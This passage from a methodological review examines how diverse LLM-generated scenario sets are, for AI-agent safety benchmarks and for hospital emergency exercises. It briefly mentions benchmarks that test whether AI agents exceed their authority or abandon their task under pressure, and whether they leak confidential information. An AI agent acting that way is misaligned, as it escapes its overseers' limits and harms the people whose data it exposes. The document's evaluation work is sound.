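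Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) used more human-written examples in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. Their system tests whether AI agents stay within their authority and keep to their task when someone pressures them. For each of 16 types of risk, experts wrote seven complete scenarios and GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more. A filter kept 60 of the 100, based on quality scores and limits on how many could share a theme, field of work or way of using tools. This left 960 generated scenarios and 112 human-written ones.

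Because every type has exactly 67 scenarios, the set has perfect coverage of its 16 types and an effective number of 16. Any generator that filled this quota would get the same scores, so they don't show whether the 60 generated scenarios of each type have 60 different plots or repeat the seven that the experts wrote. To find out, someone could label the plots within a few types and count how many differ from all seven examples.

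Two people also checked whether each of 160 generated scenarios had the right risk label, was realistic and gave the agent suitable tools, and 95.9% of their judgements were passes. A scenario could pass all three checks and still nearly duplicate another.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did check for repetition in a similar set of 160 workplace scenarios about sharing confidential information. An embedding analysis found little overlap between scenarios, either within or across eight industries. This is somewhat reassuring, especially within an industry, where scenarios use similar vocabulary, but an embedding check can miss a repeated plot if the roles and details change.

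### What the workplace scenarios left out

The 8,356 workplace scenarios described earlier show that a large set can still have gaps. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, GPT-4o-mini received descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and wrote up to five risks from AI agents for each. The team then sorted the risks using 15 categories. Two of these, mistakes by agents and the erosion of workers' skills, accounted for 51.9% of the scenarios. The published counts give an effective number of about 8 categories, and one category, geopolitical and security risks, had no generated scenarios.

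Adding 222 real incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a red-team study revealed a category of risk that thousands of generated scenarios had missed. The omission may be due more to the prompt than to the model, since a request about one nurse's or manager's task is unlikely to produce a story about international conflict. The prompt also limited the number of risks per task to avoid very speculative ones. A planner who wanted scenarios about international conflict would have to ask about the whole organisation or the country.

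Neither the workers' ratings (4.03 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality) nor those of a language model that rated the full set (4.81 and 1.80) could have revealed this gap, because neither measure compares a scenario with the rest of the set. Plausibility measures whether the incident could happen, and originality measures how far the scenario departs from what the rater already knows. A model trained on a large amount of text might therefore give lower originality ratings than a worker. Ten copies of one surprising scenario could all score highly for originality if ten different people rated them.

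### What people and past incidents can add

Having people write before the model does has more experimental support than any other measure that relies on people, chiefly from Dong and Yakura's study of metaphors. Planners could ask several people to list incidents alone, before they talk to each other or see a model's output. The model can then look for gaps and write the injects. Nobody appears to have tested this order of work on exercises.

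Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of what everyone has missed. Suppose a nurse lists 10 hazards, an engineer lists 12, and six appear on both lists. The nurse has named half of the engineer's hazards. If the two worked independently, the nurse has probably named about half of all the relevant hazards, which would make 20 in total:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{10 \times 12}{6} = 20.$$

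Together they have named 16, so about four are missing. Colleagues tend to overlook the same things, so the real number is probably higher. Comparing two models' lists would have the same problem, possibly a worse one.

Outsiders can reduce these shared blind spots. In Lin and colleagues' study, security professionals mostly found different vulnerabilities in the same network. Asking a neighbouring hospital, a supplier or a former patient what could go wrong would probably bring a similar benefit, but this is an extrapolation from hacking to emergency planning.

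Direct evidence supports using past incidents, which supplied a whole category that the workplace generator had missed. They work best alongside generated scenarios, because incident databases contain only harms that people noticed and reported. The databases are therefore poor at capturing slow changes such as a loss of skills, which made up 21.3% of the generated set. A hospital could collect cases from other regions and countries to cover disasters it has never had.

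Planners can also reserve some exercises for rare hazards. The argument for this is based on arithmetic rather than a trial. Suppose a hospital runs twelve exercises a year from model-written scenarios, and each of the ten rare hazards on its register has a 1% chance of appearing in any one scenario. Over four years, or 48 exercises, each hazard has a 38% chance of appearing at least once, so staff would practise about four of the ten. If the planner instead reserves three exercises a year and works through the list, staff will practise all ten in the same period. This takes up a quarter of the programme and leaves nine exercises a year for common emergencies. The planner should choose the hazards for the reserved exercises before asking the model for scenarios, to avoid replacing one with yet another persuasive ransomware scenario.
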